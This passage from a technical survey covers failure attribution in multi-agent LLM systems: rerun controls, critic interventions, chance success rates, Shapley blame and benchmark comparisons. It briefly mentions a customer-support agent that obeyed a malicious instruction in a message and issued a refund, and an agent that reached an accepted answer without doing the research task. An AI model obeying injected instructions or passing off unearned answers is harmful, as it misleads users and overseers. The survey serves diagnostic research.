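In the trip example, a placebo at step 74 might tell the lodging agent to continue carefully. If this helped as much as a message about nightly prices, the improvement would be weak evidence that the misread price caused the failure.

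The wrong-step control needs a carefully chosen location. A message about nightly prices inserted before step 72 would still be in the lodging agent's history at step 74. It could still prevent the wrong note, so its success wouldn't be evidence that step 74 was harmless.

REFLECT reran its repairs at temperature 0 but its placebo and wrong-step controls at 0.2, so comparing them directly would mix the effect of the message with the effect of the temperature. A cleaner test would use the same temperature for all reruns.

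*Outcome Monitors* (2026) compared real and placebo warnings about tool calls that had failed without an error message. Across two models and 57 workflows, agents completed 26 of 114 runs without warnings, 32 with placebo warnings and 33 with real warnings. The difference between real and placebo warnings was 0.88 percentage points, with an interval from −4.39 to 6.14. Without the placebo comparison, someone might have credited the detector for a benefit that the placebos also produced.

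Changes to a permanent prompt need a placebo too. *AskALCF* (2026) tested repairs to a supercomputer's user-support system by replaying real questions through the repaired system and twice through the current one. In one run, the overall rate changed by only 0.016, although the results changed for 27 of 188 turns. With the prompt repair, results changed even for questions in the control set. The paper concludes that only a placebo prompt could separate the effect of the new instruction from the effect of changing the prompt at all.

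### When the interruption does the damage

An edit can also cause failure in a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Intervention Paradox* using a small model, the *critic*, that monitored agents and intervened when it predicted failure. The critic either undid the agent's latest action and had the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It predicted failure well, rating a failing case as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time.

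Despite this, the interventions lowered the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, from 64% to 38% or less in most settings. For GLM-4.7, the change was between zero and about −4 points. Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with this formula:

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d), where p is the failure rate without the intervention, r is the share of those failures that it turns into successes, and d is the share of successes that it turns into failures.

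On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, a pilot with Qwen-3-8B gave p = 89%, r = 12% and d = 56%. Because p exceeds the 82% threshold, the formula predicts a gain of about 5 points. In the full test, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. Intervening helped mainly because the agent had few successful runs to disrupt.

On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57.0% of the time without intervention, 51.0% with the critic, and 49.0% with interventions at random steps at the same rate. Most of the harm therefore came from interrupting the agent at all, so better timing would not have solved the problem. Nearly all of the harm followed interventions at the first two steps, where the agent often already had the right answer. It would then abandon that answer and start an unnecessary search.

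Failure attribution starts from failed runs, so an edit has fewer successes to disrupt. But some null reruns of a failed run succeed, and an edit can make those fail. Suppose 70% of null reruns fail, and a corrected note would rescue 30% of these but disrupt 70% of the reruns that would have succeeded. The net change in the success rate is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Reruns succeed 30% of the time with or without the correction, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the note had nothing to do with the failure. A placebo edit at the same step could reveal the disruption, since it would lower the success rate without rescuing any runs.

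The wording of the edit also matters. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the critic's generic warning with an explanation specific to the situation, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. So a correction that fails with one model and one phrasing is limited evidence about whether the step caused the failure.

### A reporting standard for claims about an agent's history

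Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard for any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history. The researcher should restore the agent and its environment to the same state, change only the part of the history that the claim blames, and let the same agent continue. They distinguish four kinds of history edit:

| Edit | Example in the trip | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Correct the price in the messages that the planner sees | Earlier mistakes in the history caused the later ones |
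| Provenance swap | Attribute the same $317 note to the user instead of the lodging agent | The planner's response depended on who supplied the price |
| Placebo history | Replace earlier messages with harmless text of the same length | The history was too long, whatever it contained |
| Counterfactual injection | Put the wrong price into a run that had the right one | The mistake is enough to cause the failure |

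These explanations call for different repairs. If the planner trusts a wrong price because of its apparent source, shortening the history won't help. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which placed the same wrong claims in a model's own reasoning and in messages from users, tools or memory. Changing the apparent source raised the rate of open corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points.

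Editing the history leaves the environment unchanged, which limits what the edit can test. If a developer corrects the price in the planner's messages but the shared blackboard still lists $317, the planner sees a contradiction that wasn't in the original run. To measure the full effect of the wrong note, the developer has to restart before the lodging agent writes it, or correct both the messages and the blackboard. Much of the damage from an error can remain in the environment. In *ChainSWE* (2026), coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when earlier bugs had been repaired correctly, but 36.5% when they built on their own earlier work.

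The standard addresses the main weakness of a finished transcript, which is that it doesn't show what the team would have done with the right price. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept either a rerun or a validated estimation method, such as a transcript judge with a reported error rate. Claims supported by neither can still be plausible, but they shouldn't count as verified by intervention.

An obvious objection is that reruns are expensive. DoVer reran each of 99 edits three times, for a total of 297 reruns across 25 failed GAIA runs, or about 12 per failure. Adding an equal number of null reruns would double that. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose an experiment, which they haven't run, with 288 starting states, eight versions of the history and three repetitions of each. It would take 6,912 reruns on its main set of tasks and could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points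 or more. Short tasks are much cheaper to test. CausalFlow's experiment on MBPP cost $9.72 in model calls.

Reruns also require access to the agent's system, which is harder to buy. A customer who uses a company's agent may have only the log, and many agent frameworks cannot save and restore a run. Hosted models may not allow exact replay, although comparing success rates does not require it. Strictly requiring reruns would therefore favor researchers who run their own models in simulated environments and could leave failures in real deployments largely unstudied.

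Researchers could answer much of this objection by validating a judge on runs they can replay and then using it on runs they can't. But this requires the two kinds of runs to be similar. Runs that depend on live websites or irreversible actions are the hardest to replay, so a judge's error rate on replayable runs may not apply to them.

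## Separating a step's effect from chance and dividing blame

A rerun can succeed by luck. Suppose 15% of null reruns of a failed trip succeed. A developer then edits a harmless step, one whose correction makes no difference, and reruns the trip three times. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.85³ = 0.39

A rule that accepts any success in three tries would therefore blame the harmless step 39% of the time. Requiring two successes out of three lowers this to

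3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 0.06

The more steps the developer tests, the more likely they are to blame a harmless one. With ten harmless steps, a developer using the any-success rule will blame at least one 99% of the time, and about four on average. With the two-of-three rule, they will blame at least one 47% of the time.

### How many findings could be luck

*CausalFlow* flags steps by the any-success rule. In DoVer, Ma and colleagues use the two-of-three rule to validate suspicions. The risk of a false finding depends on how often null reruns succeed, which varies widely between systems. This table applies both rules to the rates Huang and colleagues measured on failed runs, assuming every run has the average rate.

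| System and tasks | Null reruns that succeed | Harmless step passes "any of three" | Harmless step passes "two of three" | At least one of ten harmless steps passes "two of three" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 3% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 8% | 0.2% | 2% |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 63% | 19% | 88% |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 81% | 38% | 99% |

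On Magentic-One, chance can't explain most of DoVer's validated suspicions. DoVer validated 16 of 99 edits on the GAIA tasks from Who&When. At a null rate of 2.7%, chance alone would validate at most about three, even if all of those came from a few runs that recover easily. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from experiments with different setups. On the GSMPlus math problems, the same rule could validate more than a third of harmless edits, so validation there would be weak evidence that a suspicion was correct.

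The arithmetic applies only where chance affects the rest of the run. When CausalFlow tests a corrected program by running it, the same code should give the same result each time, so chance affects only which corrections are proposed. CausalFlow also reports a test that repeated the whole method three times on 12 failed math runs. The repair rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, less than the 8.3-point change from repairing one more run. But a stable repair rate doesn't show that the individual scores are right, because lucky successes also occur at a fairly steady rate.

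In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often failed agents succeed by chance when rerun. They restarted 536 failed runs of web tasks by three agent frameworks from the beginning, without guidance, up to three times each. At least one attempt succeeded in 6.90% of cases. Having the agent reflect on its failed answer did no better, at 4.29%, and neither did adding a separate critic, at 3.73%. Chance also affected successful runs. When they reran 54 of them three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed, even though the temperature was 0.

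In one of the lucky successes, the agent got the accepted answer without doing the task, which was to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The pages it extracted didn't contain the weather records. In one rerun, the agent still gave the accepted answer, 30%, and acknowledged that it had relied on general historical patterns.

### Null reruns and confidence intervals

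Null reruns from the same step show how much of a success rate is luck, but each rate is still an estimate and needs a confidence interval. Shah uses the Wilson interval. For x successes in n reruns, with p̂ = x/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is very wide for small samples. If none of three null reruns succeeds, it extends from 0 to 56%, so the run might still recover on its own more than half the time. The upper limit falls to 43% with no successes in five reruns and to 16% with none in 20.

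Canale and Soulis use five reruns with each edit and five null reruns. In their run with the incomplete email, seven models proposed a new email that succeeded five times out of five, compared with one success in five null reruns. If the edit made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. Two other models went back to step 34 and had the agent look up an order, which succeeded three times out of five, compared with none in the null reruns. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 17% of the time. The probability is the same for the refund edit that seemed to do harm, which had no successes compared with three in the null reruns. Five reruns are enough for their benchmark, which averages over 62 failed runs, but seldom enough to diagnose a single run.

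The number of reruns needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₀ to p₁ with 95% confidence, each side needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

If the null rate is 15%, detecting a correction that raises the success rate to 65% takes about 12 reruns in each group. Detecting a rise to 45% takes 33 per group, and a rise to 25% takes almost 250. Testing one step for a 30-point effect therefore takes 66 reruns, and testing ten steps takes 660, while DoVer uses about 12 per failed GAIA run.

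Testing many steps also requires a stricter standard. With 95% intervals, a harmless step shows a false improvement about 2.5% of the time, so testing ten harmless steps has a 22% chance of producing at least one false improvement. Luan and colleagues and Canale and Soulis use the *Holm correction*, which sorts the results from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large by chance. With ten tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on, and the procedure stops at the first one that misses its threshold. Meeting the strictest threshold would take about 56 reruns on each side instead of 33.

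A developer shouldn't use the same reruns to choose a suspect and to measure its effect. Suppose ten harmless steps each get three reruns, and each rerun has a 15% chance of success. The step with the most successes will have a success rate of about 50% on average, by luck alone. The 3.5% null rate that Canale and Soulis report for their selected failures has a milder version of this problem. They kept a failure only if at most one of its five null reruns succeeded, and they calculated the average from those same reruns, so the true rate is probably higher. Their scores avoid this problem because they use fresh null reruns.

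Testing in two stages takes fewer reruns. The developer could first rerun each of ten edited steps ten times and keep those with at least three successes. At the rates above, this would keep a real cause with a 30-point effect 90% of the time and a harmless step 18% of the time. The developer would then test the remaining steps with fresh reruns, 33 on each side. If one of the ten steps is a real cause, this takes about 270 reruns on average instead of 660, but the first stage misses the real cause 10% of the time.

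Using the same random draws with and without the edit, a technique called *common random numbers*, would also reduce the number of reruns needed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did this for simulated tools by restoring the position of the random number stream. If every run that succeeds without the edit also succeeds with it, detecting a rise in the success rate from 15% to 45% takes about 19 matched pairs, instead of 33 reruns with the edit and 33 without. The saving would be smaller in practice because the model's own random sampling is hard to match after an edit.

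Luan and colleagues compared their repair method with restarts at other steps. Their method made a single edit at a step with visible symptoms, using advice based on those symptoms, and rescued 20.15% of the 536 failures. Restarting once at a random step without that evidence rescued 3.73%, and restarting at the last step rescued 1.31%. With this many failures, the gap is far too large to be luck, but it doesn't show that they had found the right step, because the advice might have worked at other steps too.

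### Redrawing a step also redraws the later ones

Shah's method resamples each step in turn from the unchanged model, so it doesn't need a corrected action. It then lets the agent continue and measures how far the failure rate falls below that of the recorded run, which counts as 100%. The difficulty is that the agent also remakes all its later decisions.

Suppose an agent arranges a trip in three steps. It writes a plan, notes a hotel price and sends the itinerary. Only the note affects the outcome, and the agent misreads the price 30% of the time.

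| Step where the rerun starts | Decisions the agent makes again | Failure rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plan, note, itinerary | 30% | 0.7 |
| Note | Note, itinerary | 30% | 0.7 |
| Itinerary | Itinerary | 100% | 0 |

The plan appears to matter as much as the note, but only because restarting from the plan gives the agent another chance to read the price. So the size of the effect can't identify the cause. Shah's *point-of-commitment rule* selects the last step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. Here that step is the note, because redrawing any later step doesn't save the trip.

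The rule gives a different answer when the agent has a later chance to recover. Suppose the agent checks the budget between the note and the itinerary, and this check catches a wrong price half the time but missed it in the recorded run. If the note is redrawn, the trip fails only when the agent misreads the price again and the check misses the error again. This happens in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of reruns, so the note's effect is 0.85. Redrawing the check gives a failure rate of 50%, so its effect is 0.5, and the itinerary's is still 0. The rule therefore selects the check, while Who&When's definition would select the note.

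A developer can use the same reruns to find the origin. The trip's chance of success was 85% before the agent wrote the wrong note, 50% after the note and zero after the failed check. So the note lowered the chance by 35 percentage points, the failed check lowered it by 50, and the plan did not lower it. The note is the origin because it is the earliest step with a drop distinguishable from zero. Detecting a drop from 85% to 50% would take about 25 reruns from each step, so a developer could report both the origin and the last chance to recover without extra reruns.

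More data can also make the rule less useful. Suppose the agent has a 3% chance of noticing the wrong price while it writes the itinerary. Twenty reruns from there would usually include one rescue or none, and the rule would probably still select an earlier step. Five hundred reruns would include about 15 rescues, enough to exclude zero, and the rule would select the itinerary. A grader that wrongly passes 3% of failed plans would have the same effect. Shah warns that graders based on language models add noise and recommends rule-based ones when people need to trust the results. Requiring a minimum effect, such as 10 points, would deal with both cases, but somebody has to choose the minimum.

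### Two errors that cause a failure only together

Testing steps one at a time also gives misleading totals when errors interact. Suppose a trip fails only if the lodging agent misreads the price and the verifier skips its check. Both errors occurred in the recorded run. When the agents redraw these steps, each error recurs with probability 0.3, independently of the other.

Let v(S) be the failure rate when the steps in the set S stay as recorded and the agents redraw the others. Then

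- v(neither) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- v(price) = 0.3
- v(check) = 0.3
- v(both) = 1

Redrawing only the lodging agent's price, with the check still skipped, lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Redrawing only the check also has an effect of 0.7. These effects add up to 1.4, but redrawing both steps lowers the failure rate by only 0.91. The sum is too high because redrawing either step can break the same combination, so some prevented failures are counted twice.

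The *Shapley value* divides the 0.91 without overcounting. It adds the recorded steps back one at a time, measures how much each raises the failure rate, and averages over all possible orders. With two steps there are two orders:

- If the misread price comes back first, it raises the failure rate from 0.09 to 0.3, which is 0.21.
- If the skipped check is already back, the price raises the failure rate from 0.3 to 1, which is 0.7.

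The average is (0.21 + 0.7)/2 = 0.455. The check gets the same share by the same calculation, and the two shares add up to 0.91.

The shares needn't be equal. In the earlier example, where the check missed a wrong price half the time, the four failure rates are 0.15, 0.5, 0.3 and 1. The note's share is then (0.35 + 0.7)/2 = 0.525 and the check's is (0.15 + 0.5)/2 = 0.325. The note gets most of the blame, although the point-of-commitment rule selects the check.

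### Two errors that are each enough

The Fort Lauderdale trip may have failed for two separate reasons, the misread price and the violations of common sense. Suppose each is enough to make a plan fail, and each recurs with probability 0.3. If the agents redraw both steps, the plan succeeds only when neither error recurs, so

v(neither) = 1 − 0.7² = 0.51

If either recorded error stays, the plan always fails and v = 1. Redrawing one error while keeping the other therefore leaves v at 1, so each error looks harmless.

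The Shapley value avoids this by averaging each error's effect over the two orders in which the errors can be restored. The error restored first raises the failure rate from 0.51 to 1, an increase of 0.49, and the second adds nothing. Each error is first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.49/2 = 0.245.

This table compares the two kinds of failure, including what happens when the agent also redraws everything after the chosen step.

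| | Both errors needed | Either error enough |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of redrawing one error with the other held fixed | 0.7 each | 0 each |
| Effect of restarting at the earlier error | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Effect of restarting at the later error | 0.7 | 0 |
| Step selected by the point-of-commitment rule | The later error | The earlier error |
| Shapley value | 0.455 each | 0.245 each |

When a run contains several errors, the point-of-commitment rule always selects one, and which one depends on how the errors combine. The rule correctly identifies when the run became bound to fail. But if either of two errors was enough to cause the failure, a developer who repaired only the earlier one would find that the recorded run still fails.

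A Shapley value also doesn't estimate how much a repair would help. When the trip fails only if both errors occur, 9% of fresh trips fail, and preventing either error would lower that to zero, a gain of 9 percentage points. When either error is enough, 51% of fresh trips fail, and preventing one error would lower that to 30%, a gain of 21 points. The repair helps more in the second case, even though each error has a smaller Shapley value there.

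These values also depend on how often the agent repeats its mistakes. If each error recurs with probability q when its step is redrawn, each error's Shapley value is (1 − q²)/2 when both errors are needed and (1 − q)²/2 when either is enough. Both values fall to zero as q rises to 1, so a habitual error gets hardly any blame under this method. The lodging agent's misreading may be such an error.

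### The cost of sampling

The number of sets doubles with each added step, so the 223 steps of the Fort Lauderdale trip have about 10⁶⁷ sets. Shah therefore estimates Shapley values from a random sample of step orders and pairs each order with its reverse, so that a step that comes early in one comes late in the other.

For a run of ten steps, the estimate would still take about 10,000 reruns, with 100 orders and ten reruns for each set. If only two of the ten steps mattered, and the trip failed only when both went wrong, the 95% interval around 0.455 would be about ±0.06 with unpaired orders and ±0.03 with reversed pairs. Shah's tool calculates Shapley values only on request and stops when it reaches a preset budget. For most failures, it makes more sense to narrow the run to two or three suspects before calculating their shares.

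Shah does some extra computation to keep the intervals reliable. For example, the empty set occurs in every order, and the tool estimates its failure rate again each time instead of reusing one estimate. If a reused estimate came out at 0.02 instead of 0.09 by chance, every order would contain the same error, and their close agreement would make the interval too narrow. The tool also doesn't cut an order short when the failure rate seems to have settled, since a decisive late step could then go unmeasured.

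With real agents, keeping a later step fixed while redrawing an earlier one can force the agent to contradict itself, and more reruns won't solve this. One set of reruns for the Fort Lauderdale trip keeps the recommendation at step 83 but redraws the note at step 74. The lodging agent might now write that Lefferts Garden costs $634 for two nights, and the tool would still force it to recommend the apartment at $317. No agent would normally behave this way, so it is unclear what the resulting failure rate measures. There might also be no step 83 to force if the agent finished its search in fewer steps.

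### What Shah's validation covers

Shah tested the method on two small simulated causal models for which the right answer is known. The first had three steps, of which the middle one was pivotal. The point-of-commitment rule selected that step, and redrawing the step after it had no significant effect. The second model had two steps that caused a failure only in combination and a third that was irrelevant. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, close to the exact values of 0.455, 0.455 and 0. As expected, the single-step effects added up to more than the true total.

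The paper also reports that the Shapley values summed to 0.909, against an exact 0.91. The sum would be about right even if the method divided the blame wrongly, because in every order the increases add up to the difference between holding all the steps and holding none. The individual values do test how the method divides blame, but they come from a single interaction between two steps.

These tests show that the calculations work when every step is a simple random draw and the number of steps is fixed. They don't cover long histories, repeated mistakes or actions held fixed that no longer fit the run. The paper also demonstrates the tool on a customer-support agent that obeyed a malicious instruction in a message and issued a refund. The tool selected the decision to refund rather than the refund call that followed. This is sensible, but one demonstration isn't enough to estimate an error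 rate.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that Shah proposes measuring how often a replayed agent repeats its recorded actions but reports no figure, so some of a step's apparent effect could come from an imperfect restore. A stronger test would be to plant known errors in a real agent's runs, some that matter alone and others that matter only in combination, and count how often the method finds them.

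## How the methods compare on benchmarks

Most published comparisons of attribution methods report step accuracy on Who&When. In this table, the short logs are the 126 from automatically built teams, and the other 58 logs come from Magentic-One.

| Kind of method | Method | Model | Has the correct answer | Short logs | Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | Random step | – | – | 19.1% | 4.2% |
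| Transcript judge | All-at-once | GPT-4o | Yes | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Transcript judge | Step-by-step | GPT-4o | Yes | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Transcript judge | Binary search | GPT-4o | Yes | 24.0% | 6.9% |
| Transcript judge | All-at-once | Opus-5 | No | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Transcript judge | Step-by-step | Opus-5 | No | 42.4% | 25.9% |
| Panel of judges | ECHO | Not stated | No | 27.2% | 26.8% |
| Judge with checkers | RAFFLES | Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 51.6% | 27.6% |
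| Counting across reruns | FAMAS | Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 23.8% | 41.4% |
| Trained judge | AgenTracer-8B | Qwen3-8B | No | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Causal discovery | CDC-MAS | GPT-4o | No | 36.2% | 18.2% |
| Simulated counterfactual | A2P | GPT-4o | No | 47.5% | 29.3% |
| Dependency graph | CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| Dependency graph | CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| Dependency graph | CHIEF | Opus-5 | No | 45.2% | 19.0% |
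| Dependency graph | Adaptive Influence Graph | Opus-5 | No | 55.2% | 29.3% |

The figures come from the methods' own papers and from comparison tables by Bakish and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, who built CHIEF. Zhu and colleagues list FAMAS among the methods that work without the task's correct answer, but Wang and colleagues list it among those that have the answer. Wang and colleagues seem right in practice, because FAMAS has to sort its reruns into successes and failures, which requires the answer on these tasks.

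In the table, a dependency-graph method scores best on the short logs, and FAMAS, which counts patterns and has no causal model, scores best on the Magentic-One logs. But most pairs of rows don't isolate the effect of causal structure, because the rows also differ in model, prompt and access to the answer.

### Evidence that causal structure helps

Comparisons that keep the model fixed are more informative. With Opus-5 and neither method given the answer, the Adaptive Influence Graph found the labelled step in 69 of 125 short logs, and an all-at-once judge found it in 58. The model's content filter rejected the one remaining short log. On the Magentic-One logs, the graph found 17 labelled steps and the judge found 13. The graph's accuracy on the short logs was similar with DeepSeek-V3.2 (53.2%), Sonnet-4 (54.0%), GPT-5.6-sol (54.8%) and Opus-5 (55.2%).

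The gain was largest for late errors, where tracing should help most. When the labelled step was step 5 or later in a short log, Sonnet-4 found it 10.8% of the time from the raw log and 40.5% with the graph. In 76% of its wrong answers from the raw log, it still named the right agent. Bakish and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph helps the model trace consequences back to their source. That is plausible, but part of the gain probably comes from the layout, because grouping consecutive steps by the same agent accounted for most of Sonnet-4's overall improvement.

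GraphTracer and AgenTracer-8B are trained judges, both 8-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on artificial failure data. GraphTracer's training examples come from graphs that show which information each step used. In the figures that Wang and colleagues collected, GraphTracer scored 44.4% on the short logs and 28.0% on the Magentic-One logs without the answer, about seven points more than AgenTracer-8B on each. The training sets also differ in other ways, so the graphs may not account for the whole difference.

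Ma and colleagues tested CDC-MAS, the causal discovery method, on TRAIL as well as Who&When. TRAIL is a benchmark of traces with labelled errors. CDC-MAS located 44.6% of the errors in web research tasks and 14.3% in coding tasks, while the other methods averaged 24.8% and 10.5%. Those averages include the weakest methods, though, so they are easier to beat than the best competing method's scores.

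### What numbering the steps does

A much simpler change produced gains of similar size. While reproducing the all-at-once judge for DoVer, Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o named a step number beyond the end of the log in 13.8% of the Magentic-One logs and 20.6% of the short ones. The original prompt didn't number the steps, so the model had to count them. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps, the impossible answers disappeared. They then added a reminder of the human annotators' guidelines, such as choosing the agent first and then that agent's first mistake.

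| All-at-once judge, with the correct answer | Short logs | Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original prompt | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o, numbered steps | 40.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o, numbered steps and guidelines | 35.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5, numbered steps and guidelines | 45.8% | 23.6% |

Most of the improvement came from numbering the steps in the logs. The guidelines raised the score by three points on the Magentic-One logs and lowered it by five on the short ones, but with three runs per prompt, both differences could be chance. Accuracy at naming the agent changed by only a few points. GPT-4o seems to have lost many points by miscounting steps, so its original score probably understates how well it can interpret the logs.

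Miscounting would also explain why some judges do worse than chance. A random guess finds the labelled step in 19.1% of the short logs, but GPT-4o scored 12.5% in the first table and Qwen3-8B scored 5.6% in the AgenTracer experiments. A model that merely failed to understand the logs should do about as well as random guessing. Scores well below chance suggest a systematic problem, such as numbering steps from one when the labels start at zero.

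The papers on CHIEF and CDC-MAS both compare their methods with the low scores of the original judges, which weakens the evidence for causal methods. On the Magentic-One logs, with the task's correct answer provided, CHIEF scored 29.3% and its all-at-once baseline 5.2%, a difference of 14 logs. CHIEF's lead over GPT-4o with the improved prompt is about three logs. On the short logs, CHIEF has a clearer lead, with 52.0% against 40.5% at best, but it also used a newer model.

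RAFFLES's lead over a one-shot judge shrinks when near misses count as correct. With Llama 3.3 70B on the short logs, Zhu and colleagues found that RAFFLES identified the exact step 43.7% of the time, compared with 19.1% for the judge. When they also accepted the steps immediately before and after, the scores were 58.7% and 49.2%, which reduced the lead from 25 points to 10. On the Magentic-One logs, accepting answers up to five steps away reduced it from 14 points to 3. A developer who reads the steps around the suggested one would therefore gain less from RAFFLES than the exact-step scores imply.

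The same model can score very differently as a plain judge in different papers. Three papers tested Claude Sonnet 4 by having it read whole short logs without the answer. Its step accuracy was 20.6% in the experiments of Bakish and colleagues, 29.4% in those of Zhu and colleagues and 38.8% in *AgenTracer*. The most likely reasons are differences in the prompt and the log's format. This 18-point spread is larger than most differences that papers attribute to their methods, so a new method's lead over a plain judge means little unless the judge's prompt was written with equal care.

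CHIEF's lead disappeared when Bakish and colleagues ran its released code on Opus-5 without the answer. It found 57 labelled steps in the short logs and 11 in the Magentic-One logs, while the all-at-once judge on the same model found 58 and 13. The step-by-step judge found 15 in the Magentic-One logs. When the methods had the answer, CHIEF found 16 steps in the Magentic-One logs and the all-at-once judge found 11, and the two did about equally well on the short logs. Wang and colleagues caution that their prompts may not suit every model. In their own tests with six models, CHIEF's accuracy on the short logs ranged from 32.5% to 52.0%. CHIEF's published lead therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to a strong model, though these results don't show that a causal graph is useless to one.

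### How well 58 logs can separate the methods

CHIEF, A2P and the Adaptive Influence Graph each found 17 of the 58 labelled steps in the Magentic-One logs. RAFFLES found 16 with up to five extra rounds, and the step-by-step judge on Opus-5 found 15. These differences amount to one or two logs, at 1.7 percentage points per log, and the 95% Wilson interval for 17 out of 58 is 19% to 42%. The scores therefore give no reason to prefer a method that builds a causal graph to one that doesn't.

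FAMAS has a larger lead, with 24 logs right, but its interval, 30% to 54%, still overlaps with CHIEF's. Because both methods diagnosed the same logs, a proper test would count the logs that only one of them got right, which can't be worked out from the published totals. If FAMAS got all 17 of CHIEF's logs right and seven more, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If both got only seven of the same logs right, which is the average for unrelated methods, FAMAS alone would be right on 17 and CHIEF alone on 10, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 25% of the time.

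FAMAS's score may also be inflated because it ranks actions rather than steps. One action can cover several similar steps, so naming the right action is easier than naming the exact step. On the short logs, FAMAS found only 30 of 126 root causes, not far above the 24 that random guesses would average. Its results show that a method can do well on long logs without a causal model, but they don't show that counting works better in general. Its advantage on the Magentic-One logs could come from having 20 extra runs of each task, which none of the other methods in the table had.

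The CDC-MAS figures are much less certain. They may come only from the 10% of Who&When that Ma and colleagues set aside for testing, which is about 18 logs. If so, 18.2% on the Magentic-One logs is about one success in six, with an interval from 3% to 56%. For the short logs, five successes in 13 would give an interval from 18% to 64%. Ma and colleagues report that their main improvements are statistically significant over five runs, but rerunning a method on the same few logs measures only how much its answers vary, so it can't show how the method would do on other logs.

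The baseline scores that Ma and colleagues report seem to come from a different set of logs. Their all-at-once scores match the ones Who&When originally reported to two decimal places, which would be surprising if they had rerun the judge on about 18 logs.

CDC-MAS is also less accurate than the all-at-once judge at naming the responsible agent in the short logs (48.5% to 54.3%). This matters because CDC-MAS looks for the step only among the actions of the agent it has chosen, so a wrong agent leads to a wrong step. Its higher step accuracy means it often finds the right step once it has the right agent. But the plain judge's problem with step numbers affects only its step accuracy, so agent accuracy may be the fairer comparison.

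LongRCA Bench (Zhang et al.) compares six methods on all 184 Who&When logs, using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for each. The three original judges, ECHO, and the dependency-graph method FALAT had step accuracies between 30.4% and 36.4%, or 56 to 67 logs. RCTA reached 41.8%. The differences between the five older methods are small enough to be chance, so on Who&When the choice of model and prompt seems to matter more than whether the method traces dependencies.

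### Results on longer natural failures

LongRCA Bench can separate methods better because it has 1,140 traces, all of natural failures. This table gives the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Method | Responsible role | Exact step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once judge | 26.2% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| Step-by-step judge | 22.2% | 5.3% | 16.9% |
| Binary search judge | 23.0% | 3.4% | 13.3% |
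| ECHO | 27.5% | 13.2% | 24.7% |
| FALAT | 19.0% | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% | 37.4% |

FALAT came last, although its difference from the binary search judge is small enough to be chance. It trailed the all-at-once judge, ECHO and RCTA by more than sampling error can explain. The intervals for exact step accuracy are about 2% to 4% for FALAT, 6% to 9% for the all-at-once judge, 11% to 15% for ECHO and 22% to 27% for RCTA.

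The result depends on the model, however. Zhang and colleagues also ran the methods with five models on a fixed sample of 200 traces, 40 from each of the benchmark's five sources. These are the exact step accuracies:

| Model | All-at-once judge | ECHO | FALAT | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5% | 13.0% | 2.5% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5% | 18.0% | 14.5% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 18.5% | 14.0% | 30.0% |
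| Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 20.5% | 18.0% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3.5% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 13.5% |

FALAT beat the all-at-once judge with three of the five models. Its poor result on the full benchmark is therefore evidence about FALAT with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, not about dependency tracing in general. A lack of model capability doesn't obviously explain that result, since FALAT did much better with the small Qwen model. But ECHO, which uses a panel and a vote instead of a graph, beat FALAT with four of the five models. Overall, these results provide little evidence that dependency tracing helps on long logs.

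### What RCTA does differently

RCTA stands for Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution. It works in two stages and doesn't rerun the agent.

RCTA first cuts the log into segments of consecutive steps. A model summarizes each segment in relation to the task and proposes steps that might have contributed to the failure. RCTA then combines the summaries into an outline of the run's subgoals and conflicts, ranks the proposed steps, and retrieves their original text. The final judge reads a short list of unaltered steps, with the summaries as background. ECHO instead shortens steps by a rule based on their distance from the step being examined.

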